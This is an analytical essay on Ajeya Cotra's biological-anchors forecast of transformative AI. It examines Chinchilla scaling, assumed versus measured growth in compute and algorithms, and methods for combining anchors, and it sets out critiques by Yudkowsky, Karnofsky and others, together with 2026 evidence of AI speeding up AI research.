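Cotra also acknowledged social pressures on her. A large change would make people trust her earlier reasoning less, which gave her an incentive to update too slowly. On the other hand, most of her friends believed in short timelines, and many, like her, had built their careers around AI risk. She had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, though she thought most people in the world would call them too short. She didn't know how to correct for these pressures.

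### Chinchilla, and whether a cheaper recipe can delay TAI

Cotra also gave reasons for longer timelines, though she thought they were much weaker overall. The most disputed was a 2022 result from DeepMind about how much data a language model needs.

DeepMind's researchers trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more data. In one method, they fixed the amount of computation, tried models of different sizes, and looked for the size with the lowest error. They found that developers should increase model size and the amount of data at the same rate.

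DeepMind then tested this on a new model called Chinchilla, which used the same amount of computation as its earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) and four times as much data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks, including MMLU, where it scored 67.5%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) rechecked the analysis and found that developers could still rely on its recommendations.

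Rohin Shah compared the new rule with OpenAI's older one in the July 2022 issue of his *Alignment Newsletter*. If computation increases tenfold, the model should be 5.5 times as large and trained on 1.8 times as much data under the older rule, whereas both should increase by a factor of 3.2 under the new one.

Cotra's draft assumed that data grows as P⁰·⁸, where P is the number of parameters. The new result implies that it grows in proportion to P. The change was smaller for her than for the field because, under the older rule as Shah describes it, data grows only as about P⁰·³⁵.

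The result still increases the computation needed to train a brain-sized network. The blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* asked what it meant for the biological-anchors model. The researcher Jacob Hilton replied that if, for example, a transformative model has 100,000 times as many parameters as current ones, it needs 100,000⁰·² = 10 times as much computation as the draft estimated. He thought this would delay the biological-anchors forecast by a few years, to the extent that a reader relies on the neural network anchors.

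Chinchilla used about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a network with Cotra's central value of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs 6 × 10¹⁵ data points, about nine times as many as the draft's formula gives. That increase would cancel nearly all of the price correction for the short-, medium- and long-horizon anchors. The real effect on the model is smaller because, as nostalgebraist noticed, the draft already allowed for a wide range of exponents and gave substantial probability to data growing at least as fast as parameters.

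Several readers disagreed with Cotra that Chinchilla was a reason to expect TAI later, and thought it should move the forecast earlier. They argued that Chinchilla showed how to get better performance from the same amount of computation, and that anyone who preferred the old method could still use it. Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar point to Hilton, arguing that the result should shorten timelines overall.

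Cotra answered that it depends on how you make the forecast. Someone who extrapolates from the abilities of existing models should expect TAI sooner, since each FLOP now goes further. Her model instead fixes the size of the network by comparison with the brain and then estimates how much data that network needs, which was now more than before. Shah agreed that changing only the data requirement lengthens the model's timelines. He saw no obvious reason to change the assumed size of the network, so perhaps people who rely on the model should expect TAI later.

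nostalgebraist thought the result should bring the real date closer while pushing the model's date back. He found this a weird feature of biological anchors. The model waits for a network that is expensive enough to run, and doesn't notice if smaller networks become more capable in the meantime.

The readers are right that discovering a better recipe can't delay TAI, but it can show that an earlier estimate of the training requirement was too low. If a transformative model needs as many parameters as the brain, and enough data to make full use of them, then the old recipe would have produced an undertrained model that fell short, and the requirement was always higher than Cotra had thought.

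The weak point is the assumption that the network has to be that large. Several readers argued that brains are probably far from the ideal balance between size and data. An animal can't easily double its data, because it would have to take twice as long to grow up and might die before reproducing. Evolution may therefore have made brains larger than they would need to be with more experience. If so, a smaller network trained on much more data could match them. Hobbhahn used a similar argument to reduce the size of the network in his version.

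Others replied that the brain may learn in a better way, so a rule fitted to language models is weak evidence about the brain. A larger network also tends to learn more from each example, which matters if TAI has to master new things quickly.

Chinchilla is therefore good evidence that the draft underestimated the data needed to train a network of a given size, and weaker evidence that it overestimated the size needed. The two errors roughly offset each other if the network can be about a third as large, because a network that size needs a ninth of the computation when data grows in proportion to parameters. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher at a quarter of its size. That comparison is between two language models, not between a model and a brain, but it makes a similar reduction seem plausible, and I don't think the result justified a later forecast overall.

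### Slow sales and possible regulation

Cotra was also somewhat surprised that companies had not made more money from language models by 2022. She had expected products such as assistants that write emails and do simple shopping, or coding assistants that programmers liked more than OpenAI's Codex. Perhaps language models were less impressive than they had seemed, or harder to turn into useful products than she had thought. One reader suggested instead that large companies feared bad publicity if a public model said something harmful. The low revenue was a reason for longer timelines, but it was soon no longer persuasive, given how much AI companies were earning by 2025.

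Another reader objected that Cotra's 2020 model left out regulation. If computation is the main constraint on AI, governments could intervene at chip factories, which cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. Governments had also taken drastic action against the pandemic in 2020. If regulation delayed TAI by 20 years, a forecast that ignored it would look bad in hindsight. Others expected governments to react too late, or to want the technology for themselves. Cotra did not list regulation among her reasons for the 2022 update.

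### Does 10% by 2026 fit with 15% by 2030?

Cotra mentioned in passing that her probability now reached 10% in about 2026. A reader pointed out that this fits badly with the rest of her forecast, which would then put 10% in 2022 to 2026, 5% in 2026 to 2030, and 20% in 2030 to 2036. The average chance per year would fall from 2.5 percentage points to 1.25 and then rise to 3.3. The reader suggested that she move the 10% to 2027 or 2028. Another reader drew the curve and thought 5% by 2026 looked more sensible.

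As one reader noted, the rapid growth in computation might reach its limits before 2026. That could explain the dip, because TAI would be more likely during that growth than just after it. But it doesn't explain why the chance should then rise so sharply after 2030.

Cotra partly agreed. She said 10% by 2026 did look a bit too high and she was tempted to move the 10% date to 2027 or 2028, but that such intuitions changed from day to day. She did not publish a corrected figure in the essay.

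She was less willing to concede on the other end of the curve, where the average chance falls from 3.8 points a year before 2040 to one point a year afterwards. She thought this could make sense because spending on training was growing quickly from a low level and could not keep growing at that pace for decades, so progress would slow if the boom didn't produce TAI. The reader who had raised the point accepted that growth would slow but said nobody could be sure it would happen right around 2040, and that averaging over the possible dates would give a smoother curve.

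The 2026 figure matters for anyone who wants to use the forecast later. If TAI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the first 10% of the probability is gone, and we have to divide the rest by the 90% that remains:

(35% − 10%) / (100% − 10%) = 28%

The coherence problem hardly affects this result. With 5% by 2026 instead of Cotra's original 10%, the chance by 2036 becomes 32%. The lower figure makes much more difference to the chance by 2030, raising it from about 6% to 11%.

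The same calculation with the 2020 forecast gives between 11% and 15% by 2036, since the spreadsheet gave TAI no more than a 5% chance of arriving before 2028. The 28% is adjusted only for the fact that TAI has not arrived since 2022, not for how quickly computation, spending and algorithms grew.

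## How far does the 2036 figure depend on assumed growth, and has that growth been right?

Growth in spending, hardware and algorithms determines how much of the training requirements distribution developers can reach by 2036. Taken together, Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware have held up well, but algorithms have improved much faster than she assumed.

By our reconstruction, her spreadsheet goes from about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2020 to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP of 2020-equivalent compute in 2036. That is average growth of about 2.6-fold a year. We can leave every anchor and weight alone and change only this rate. To estimate the new probability, we find the year in which her original curve reaches the same amount of computation:

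| Average growth per year, 2020–2036 | 2020-equivalent compute in 2036 | Chance that it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 9% |
| 2.6-fold (the draft) | 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 18% |
| 3-fold | 9 × 10³¹ FLOP | 24% |
| 4-fold | 9 × 10³³ FLOP | 36% |

Small differences in the growth rate matter because they compound over the 16 years from 2020 to 2036. If computation grows fourfold a year instead of twofold, there will be about 65,000 times as much of it by 2036.

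### Slower and less certain growth

Matthew Barnett objected in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* that Cotra used a single guess for each growth rate, which leaves her uncertainty about growth out of the forecast. Hobbhahn made the same criticism.

Barnett also thought Cotra's forecast assumed hardware would improve too quickly. One analysis he cited found that the price of computation had halved only about every 3.5 years over the previous decade, compared with the 2.5 years she assumed. He gave only about a 20% chance that progress would robustly speed up over the next 20 years and stay fast for another 30. He concluded that the forecast should be later and span a wider range of dates. Before 2020 he had thought AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and the draft did not change his mind much.

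One reader replied that a wider forecast also puts more probability on early dates, so Barnett's first point should raise the probability of TAI by 2030. The same reader suggested that the price of computation for training AI could fall faster than the price of computation in general, because of specialised chips and less precise arithmetic.

For 2036, Barnett's two points mostly cancel each other out. If the price of computation halves every 3.5 years, developers can afford about 3.6 times less of it by then, which lowers the probability from 18% to about 15%. If instead Cotra's figure for affordable compute is equally likely to be a hundred times too high or a hundred times too low, the probability is about 8% in the first case and 30% in the second, which averages to 19%. Barnett's criticism matters much more for the median and for the rest of the century.

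Another commenter's objection, about the rising cost of chip factories, also need not apply by 2036. The cost of a leading factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, opened a factory in 2020 that cost $17 billion. If both trends continued, by about 2080 a single factory would cost as much as the world produces in a year, but in 2036 it would cost about $270 billion, or 0.2% of world output.

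### The superforecasters' version

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk with 169 participants. Of these, 80 were superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions, and 89 were experts. Some of the questions were close to Cotra's growth assumptions, so Hadshar could put the answers into her model. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the relevant questions:

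| | Cotra | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 (her 2022 estimate) | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Time for FLOP per dollar to double | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

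The superforecasters expected slower growth than Cotra did in everything except algorithms. Some of the gap comes from how the questions were framed. For example, the superforecasters were asked about the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. The algorithms question was about image classification, where Cotra expected faster progress than on TAI.

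The disagreement about spending was more substantive and had the largest effect on the results. Cotra asked how much a company would pay for a transformative model and worked backwards from that, while many of the superforecasters multiplied the current cost of a training run by a modest factor.

Hadshar left the training requirements distribution unchanged and got these results:

| Growth inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
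|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Hadshar gives no figure for 2036, but a straight line between the 2030 and 2050 figures gives about 8% with the median inputs, 14% with the most aggressive and 3% with the most conservative. The same method gives 19% for Cotra, close to the spreadsheet's 17–18%, so it seems accurate enough here. Changing only the growth rates can therefore bring the forecast below Karnofsky's 10%.

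In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' own median probability of TAI by 2070 was 3.75%, compared with about 35% from Cotra's model with their inputs. They probably would not have accepted her framework. Their answers were also inconsistent, because they gave a 3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, which is lower than the chance they gave of the same thing happening by 2070.

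By 2023 Hadshar could check some of the inputs. FLOP per dollar had passed both Cotra's forecast and the superforecasters', and was outside the superforecasters' 90% confidence interval. At least one training run had cost more than $35 million, but none was known to have cost close to $1 billion. The superforecasters had made their predictions about two years after Cotra, and for an earlier date. Hadshar expected Cotra to be closer on hardware and spending, and the superforecasters to be closer on algorithms. When she put her own compromise between the two into the model, it gave a 53% probability of transformative AI by 2050, compared with Cotra's 46%.

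The superforecasters' spending forecast looks even worse now. Their inputs imply that the largest training run of 2036 will cost about $94 million and use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the growth rate measured since 2020, developers reached that level around the end of 2025. So I don't think their inputs are a good reason to lower the 2036 figure.

### Assumed and measured growth

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to the biological-anchors model that also allows for AI speeding up AI research. In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Davidson's model with data from Epoch AI. In February 2026 Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* applied that comparison to Cotra's draft.

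The table compares the measured rates that Alexander gives with our reconstruction of what Cotra assumed for 2020 to 2025:

| Growth per year | Cotra's draft, 2020–2025 | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training run | 2.9-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Total | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Alexander uses the figure 3.6 both for the measured growth in actual computation, before counting better algorithms, and for the total growth that Cotra and Davidson expected. For Cotra, both uses appear to be correct. Her inputs imply total growth of 3.6-fold a year up to 2025, but only about 2.2-fold a year after that, when she expected spending to grow more slowly. For Davidson, Crox gives a total of about 2.5-fold. Crox also puts the measured total at about 12-fold, slightly higher than Alexander does.

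Part of the measured growth in computation came from longer training runs, which Cotra's model ignores. Her forecast of the amount of computation was still very accurate. If GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP and the computation used in the largest run has grown 3.6-fold a year since, the largest run in 2026 uses about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Her 2020 assumptions give about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

This success may be partly luck. In 2022 Cotra found that computation had been nearly ten times cheaper than she had thought. At her corrected price, 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $130 million, whereas the draft put the cost of the largest run at about $1.3 billion by 2026. She seems to have overestimated both the price and the spending, with the two errors cancelling out.

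Cotra's main error was in the rate of algorithmic progress she assumed. Her main source was the study of image classifiers, which found a halving time of 16 months. She also cited software for a standard set of optimisation problems, which halved the time it needed every 13 months between 1996 and 2017, and a study of six older areas of computing, from which her adviser Paul Christiano estimated halving times of 13 to 36 months. She assumed slower progress than most of this evidence showed, partly because a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control.

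According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold between tasks. Researchers had already made most of the easy improvements on the image-classification task, while much more room remained at the frontier of AI. Epoch AI finds that better training techniques and data cut the computation needed to develop a model about threefold each year, which means it halves every seven or eight months.

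We can see how much this matters by keeping Cotra's assumptions about spending and hardware and changing only the algorithms:

| Improvement in algorithms per year | 2020-equivalent compute in 2036 | Chance that it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26-fold (three-year halving) | 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 18% |
| 1.7-fold (16-month halving) | 7 × 10³² FLOP | about 30% |
| 3-fold (measured) | 8 × 10³⁶ FLOP | about 50% |

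If Cotra had used her main source without adjusting it, her probability of transformative AI by 2036 would have been about 30%. If the measured rate continues until 2036, the model's median moves from 2052 to about 2036.

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 once Crox updates it with Epoch AI's numbers. But faster growth accounts for only about half of the shift from 2040, moving the date to late 2034. The rest depends on Crox's much shakier estimate that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which implied that full automation would take several thousand times less computation than Davidson had assumed.

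The measured rates also can't continue until 2036. If the largest training run grew 3.6-fold a year for another decade, it would reach about 2 × 10³² FLOP, before counting better algorithms. Crox expected energy supplies to become a constraint at around 10²⁹ FLOP and data at around 10³⁰. He thought computation could keep growing at its recent pace only until about 2030, after which a leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for each new generation of models. Cotra's forecast for 2036, about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, is slightly above Crox's energy limit.

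### Six years ahead of schedule

We can now estimate where AI stands on the model's scale. Starting from GPT-3 and growing 10.7-fold a year for six years gives:

3 × 10²³ FLOP × 10.7⁶ ≈ 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Under the 2020 assumptions, 2020-equivalent compute is only about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 and doesn't reach 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP until about 2032. Nearly all of the six-year lead over those assumptions comes from algorithms. Improving 3-fold a year makes them about 730 times more efficient in six years, whereas the draft's assumption that the compute needed halves every three years gives a factor of four.

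This assumes that better algorithms help a transformative model as much as they help the models researchers have measured. Cotra doubted this in 2020, and it's still the weakest step. If algorithms for TAI have improved only 1.7-fold a year, the total for 2026 is about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which the draft projects for about 2028, so the lead is two years instead of six.

### What is left of the lifetime anchor

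The lifetime anchor has a median of 10²⁸ FLOP, and developers have probably used more than that without producing TAI. On our bell curves, about 63% of the anchor's distribution lies below 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If we rule out that 63%, the anchor's weight falls from 5% to about 2%. The short-horizon anchor loses a third of its distribution, and its weight falls from 20% to about 15%. The medium-horizon anchor loses little, so its share of the total rises slightly.

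This is too harsh, however, because the draft defines the requirement as the computation that would be enough after two to five years of trying. When computation grows this quickly, researchers have little time to experiment at one level before reaching the next. Two years before 2026, the total was only about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, still below the lifetime anchor's median. The absence of TAI is therefore only moderate evidence against the lifetime anchor.

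Faster growth has raised the model's figure for 2036 even after we count the absence of TAI against it. Suppose growth returns to the draft's rates from 2026 onwards. Developers then have about 10³³ FLOP of 2020-equivalent compute in 2036, which the draft reaches in about 2042, with a cumulative probability of about 31%. The draft's curve gives about 11% for the amount already used, so the updated probability is:

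(31% − 11%) / (100% − 11%) ≈ 22%

If algorithms instead keep improving threefold a year, the same calculation gives about 44%. The first figure would be higher if we ruled out only the levels researchers have had two years to explore. Both calculations keep the 2020 weights and the 2020 definition of a transformative model, so neither includes Cotra's 2022 argument that AI able to do most AI research would be enough.

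### How close is AI to doing most AI research?

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic proposed several ways for outsiders to track progress inside AI companies. One is the share of AI research and development that AI does. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

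Anthropic defines Claude as "leading" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal documents and messages and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it was automated.

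The milestone is close but has not been met. If the share keeps rising by about four percentage points a month, it would pass half in early 2027. But the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest, and leading a task under supervision is easier than replacing the supervisor. A company's own model is also not an ideal way to measure how much of the company's work it does.

A better test is whether AI research has sped up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) summarises the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to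 1.4-fold when METR includes other companies' models.

Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, tried to work out what a doubling implies. Her calculation, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), has three steps:

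- Better algorithms are only one source of progress, and the other, training computation, has not sped up. Algorithms must therefore be improving perhaps 2–3 times as fast as before for the total to double.
- Researchers need computation for experiments as well as their own time. If the two matter equally, speeding up algorithms by some factor takes the square of that factor in labour, or about 4–9 times as much.
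- Each new improvement is harder to find than the last, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. She guesses about ten times as much in all.

She considers this very uncertain, but it is close to the roughly 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

Her calculation largely supports one objection to the 2022 update, that researchers who work much faster would still have to wait for experiments. By her numbers, making researchers ten times as productive only doubles overall progress. In her 2022 example, AI sped up the whole field tenfold, and Anthropic is far from that. But a doubling is still a large effect, and it could grow as the models improve.

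Other forecasters made large updates because of METR's findings. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect that at some point in 2027 a company will probably be better off with only AI researchers than with only the best human researchers, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also concluded that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought. Both updates rely on the same partly redacted investigation, so they are not independent evidence.

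### Cotra's forecasts since 2022

Cotra's more recent forecasts are mostly about specific abilities, but they point to much earlier dates than her 2022 update. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025, she was asked what she considered most likely, and said that "probably in the early 2030s" AI would outperform the best human expert at any remote computer-based task. She thought AI could be running the factories and robots needed to make more AI as little as a year or two later.

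In January 2026 she published predictions for the end of the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence:

| By the end of 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Near-full automation of AI research and development | 10% |
| AI that beats the top human expert in every field | 5% |
| AI that could sustain and expand itself without people | 2.5% |
| Permanent loss of human control over some AI systems | 0.5% |

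She defined near-full automation as the point at which the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. At the time, she thought dismissing them would almost halt progress.

The new 10% is for 2026 alone, whereas her 2022 forecast gave a 10% chance of TAI arriving at any time up to about 2026. For any single year around then, the 2022 forecast gave only about a 1–2.5% chance. If near-full automation of AI research is roughly what she meant by TAI in 2022, she had raised the chance for 2026 at least fourfold.

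In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. In January the best model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human expert five hours, and she expected that task length to rise to 24 hours by December. By early March a newer model had reached about 12 hours, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

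In August she reviewed ten of her other predictions in Planned Obsolescence (2026). AI was far ahead of them in mathematics and roughly on track in video and practical organising. For example, several AI systems had got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but no AI was close to planning a wedding by itself. Overall, AI was reaching her milestones about 30–50% faster than she had expected. She did not think she should automatically raise the probabilities in the table as a result, partly because she had chosen milestones that were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

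METR's report affected her more. In November she called it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She wrote that naively extrapolating the acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year, but she didn't present this as a forecast.

None of these forecasts directly replaces the 35%. But if she thinks AI will probably surpass human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s, her probability of TAI by 2036 should be above 50%, unless she expects such systems to take a long time to transform the economy. Her comments about robots and factories suggest that she doesn't expect a long delay.

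## Can an average of the anchors be trusted about the early years?

An average of the anchors gives a meaningful probability for 2036 if the anchors are rival answers and only one of them is right. In that case, the probability is about as reliable as the weights on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, since the other anchors add little to it that early. Some critics think Cotra combined the anchors wrongly, while others think no combination could work, because biology provides no evidence about when AI will arrive.

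### Rival answers or repeated measurements

Cotra combines the anchors in a weighted sum, which statisticians call a mixture. An anchor that makes TAI by 2036 likely therefore raises the total probability, even if the others make it very unlikely.

The economist David Roodman questioned averaging the anchors when he reviewed an early version of the draft in April 2020. He called the approach ecumenical because it gives weight to several frameworks that contradict one another. He argued that in principle they all measure the same thing. The usual Bayesian way to combine several uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their probability curves point by point and rescale the result to add up to 100%. A value keeps a high probability only if every curve gives it a reasonable probability, so when the curves are bell-shaped, the combined curve is narrower than any of them.

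Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a cheap anchor is centred on 10³¹ FLOP and an expensive one on 10³⁷ FLOP. Both are bell curves with a standard deviation of three OOMs, they have equal weight, and 10³¹ FLOP is affordable in 2036. The cheap anchor gives a 50% chance that this is enough, and the expensive one gives 2%. The mixture gives the average:

(50% + 2%) / 2 = 26%

Multiplying the two curves gives a bell curve centred halfway between them, at 10³⁴ FLOP, with a standard deviation of 3 / √2, or about 2.1 OOMs. The affordable amount is three OOMs below that centre, so the chance is only 8%.

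One reader of Roodman's review suggested two other rules. If TAI arrives when AI passes any one of several thresholds, we should use the earliest date, and if it has to pass all of them, the latest. This is how the four rules compare, treating the anchors as independent in the last two:

| Rule | What it assumes | Median requirement | Chance that 10³¹ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | One anchor is right | 10³⁴ FLOP | 26% |
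| Multiplication | Both measure the same amount | 10³⁴ FLOP | 8% |
| Minimum | Meeting either is enough | about 10³¹ FLOP | 51% |
| Maximum | TAI must meet both | about 10³⁷ FLOP | 1% |

The mixture and the multiplied curve have the same median, but the mixture makes TAI by 2036 three times as likely.

Multiplying the anchors' distributions gives strange results when they barely overlap. If each has a standard deviation of only one OOM, each gives a 0.6% chance that the requirement is within half an OOM of 10³⁴ FLOP, but the multiplied curve gives a 52% chance. Roodman acknowledged that this is weird. His explanation was that the combined curve is concentrated around the least unlikely value, given everything we know.

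The choice between mixing the curves and multiplying them matters even more with Cotra's six anchors. We use the same bell curves as in the earlier sum, with 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP affordable in 2036 and one rate of algorithmic progress for every anchor. The mixture then gives an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Multiplying the six curves gives a requirement of about 10³⁴ FLOP, with a standard deviation of only 1.2 OOMs, and the chance falls below 1%. A compromise is to raise each curve to the power of its weight before multiplying, which avoids treating every anchor as a separate piece of evidence and gives about 12%.

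Several readers defended the mixture, pointing out that the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors cannot both describe the first transformative model, so multiplying them makes no sense. Cotra also did not offer each anchor as her best estimate of the requirement, and she left the evolution anchor high, for example, as a soft upper bound.

These readers seem right about the arithmetic. Multiplication also assumes that the anchors' errors are independent, but five of the six anchors depend on the same estimate of how much computation the brain does. If that estimate is wrong, all five shift in the same direction, and multiplying them counts the same error five times.

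Roodman's broader suggestion is more convincing. He wanted to ask what could explain the disagreement between the frameworks, and whether the answer would point to a single one, instead of mechanically multiplying the curves. He came to favour a model with two levels of training. At the inner level, a network learns by adjusting its parameters, as an animal learns while it grows up. At the outer level, researchers or evolution search for a better learner design, and each step of that search requires a full inner training run.

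By Cotra's figures, one human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, so the 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP for 2036 would cover about seven million lifetimes. The forecast would then depend on whether researchers could find a learning procedure as good as a baby's in seven million tries. Estimating that would not require weighting the anchors, but it would hardly be easier.

### Does biology tell us anything about the date?

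Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), where he argues with imaginary versions of earlier forecasters and of Open Philanthropy. One of them is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain does about 10¹³ operations a second. Moravec expected both supercomputers that could match this and strong AI by about 2010. The supercomputers arrived in 2008, but strong AI did not follow.

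Yudkowsky thinks the date depends on how much computation is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computation AI takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the available computation. The brain shows how much computation evolution's design uses, but people will build AI differently.

He compares this with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He expects that if we understood how each uses computation, comparing their computation would look just as pointless.

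If he is right, averaging does not help. He writes, "Doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you." Spreading the weight over six anchors reduces the risk of relying on the wrong one, but not the risk that all six are irrelevant.

Yudkowsky also argued that a new method could make the calculation obsolete. Cotra's model already allows for steadily improving algorithms, which he calculated would mean that AI became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. A team with 2006 methods and 50 times as much computation could then have matched any AI system of 2021. He found this absurd, because researchers in 2006 had hardly any way to get better results from more computation. The winning entry in a 2007 film-recommendation contest averaged 107 small models, because training one big model did not yet help.

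His test is good evidence that assuming a steady halving time can badly understate progress, and measurements since 2020 support this. It is weaker evidence that the brain comparison is useless. A new method that reduces the computation needed would make TAI by 2036 more likely, so this objection is no reason to think 15% was too high.

It also matters less for 2036 than for later dates. Yudkowsky expected that if AI arrived around 2040, it would come by a route nobody knew in 2021, but that some researchers might already know the route if it arrived in 2025. He did not claim to know when the next big change in methods would come.

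### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky was mostly attacking assumptions that are not in Cotra's draft. Cotra argued that by the time one route to TAI is affordable, somebody will plausibly have taken that route or a cheaper one. She did not assume that researchers would build TAI with the deep learning of 2020. Each anchor also stands for a range of technical difficulty, including routes nobody has thought of.

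He said he would be interested in a forecast based on watts if AI got steadily better as it used more power, reached insect-like abilities at about an insect's power use, and was only now approaching the brain's power use. He thought something like this was true of computation.

He also defended Moravec's forecast that human-level AI would arrive in 2010–2020. Most people in 1988 would have said it was nowhere in sight. If it arrives around 2060, as Karnofsky then expected, Moravec's forecast was a better guide than their view. This defense is generous, because a forecast 40 years too early would be a poor basis for most plans.

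One reader said that Karnofsky had still assumed the point in dispute. Evolution and human researchers search for intelligence in very different ways, so the computation one search needed may be a poor guide to what the other will need. Karnofsky accepted that the comparison is loose and involves a lot of guesswork, but he did not think a difference in method refutes the guess that researchers will need no more computation than evolution did.

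A reader of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* defended the model with an argument that barely depends on biology. Computation for AI has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI has grown by only a few, so a forecast based on the inputs to AI research should give computation the most attention. This supports the half of the model that projects affordable computation, but it doesn't help estimate how much computation TAI needs.

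Events since 2021 have not settled the argument. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that, by early 2026, nothing had been as disruptive as the change Yudkowsky seemed to predict. The largest departure from trend was test-time compute, which lets an AI use more computation to reason before it answers. Alexander thinks this was important but too small to invalidate the biological-anchors model.

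A writer on LessWrong disagreed, and considered test-time compute exactly the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. The writer estimated that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas training computation had grown about a hundredfold between earlier generations. Yudkowsky says in the dialogue that even a relatively small change of method would make the calculation irrelevant if it saved enough computation, so test-time compute might count.

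But Yudkowsky also expected progress to stall not far beyond GPT-3 if developers only scaled up its design. That looks too pessimistic, although later models also used other kinds of training, so nobody has tested the prediction cleanly.

### What a bound can say about 2036

Karnofsky accepts most of the criticisms of the model but thinks it is still useful for ruling out extreme views. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he contrasts it with a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature. Cotra's model leaves out things that will almost certainly matter, such as how hard it is to find suitable training data.

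He also doubts that anyone will build TAI in one enormous training run. He expects narrow AI systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually take over broader work. He uses the model to judge which probabilities are reasonable:

| TAI by | His own probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33–90% |

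An upper bound on the computation TAI needs is most useful for later dates, because TAI becomes possible by the time somebody can afford that amount. On the draft's projections, developers could afford as much computation by 2100 as all animals have done in history. Someone who gives TAI a low probability by then has to explain why that much computation and 80 years of research would not be enough.

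There is no such argument for 2036, because the generous upper bounds on the compute requirement will all still be far out of reach by then. TAI by 2036 requires either that one of the lower anchors is right or that somebody finds a route that needs less compute. So Karnofsky's "at least 10%" is a judgement about how plausible the lower anchors are.

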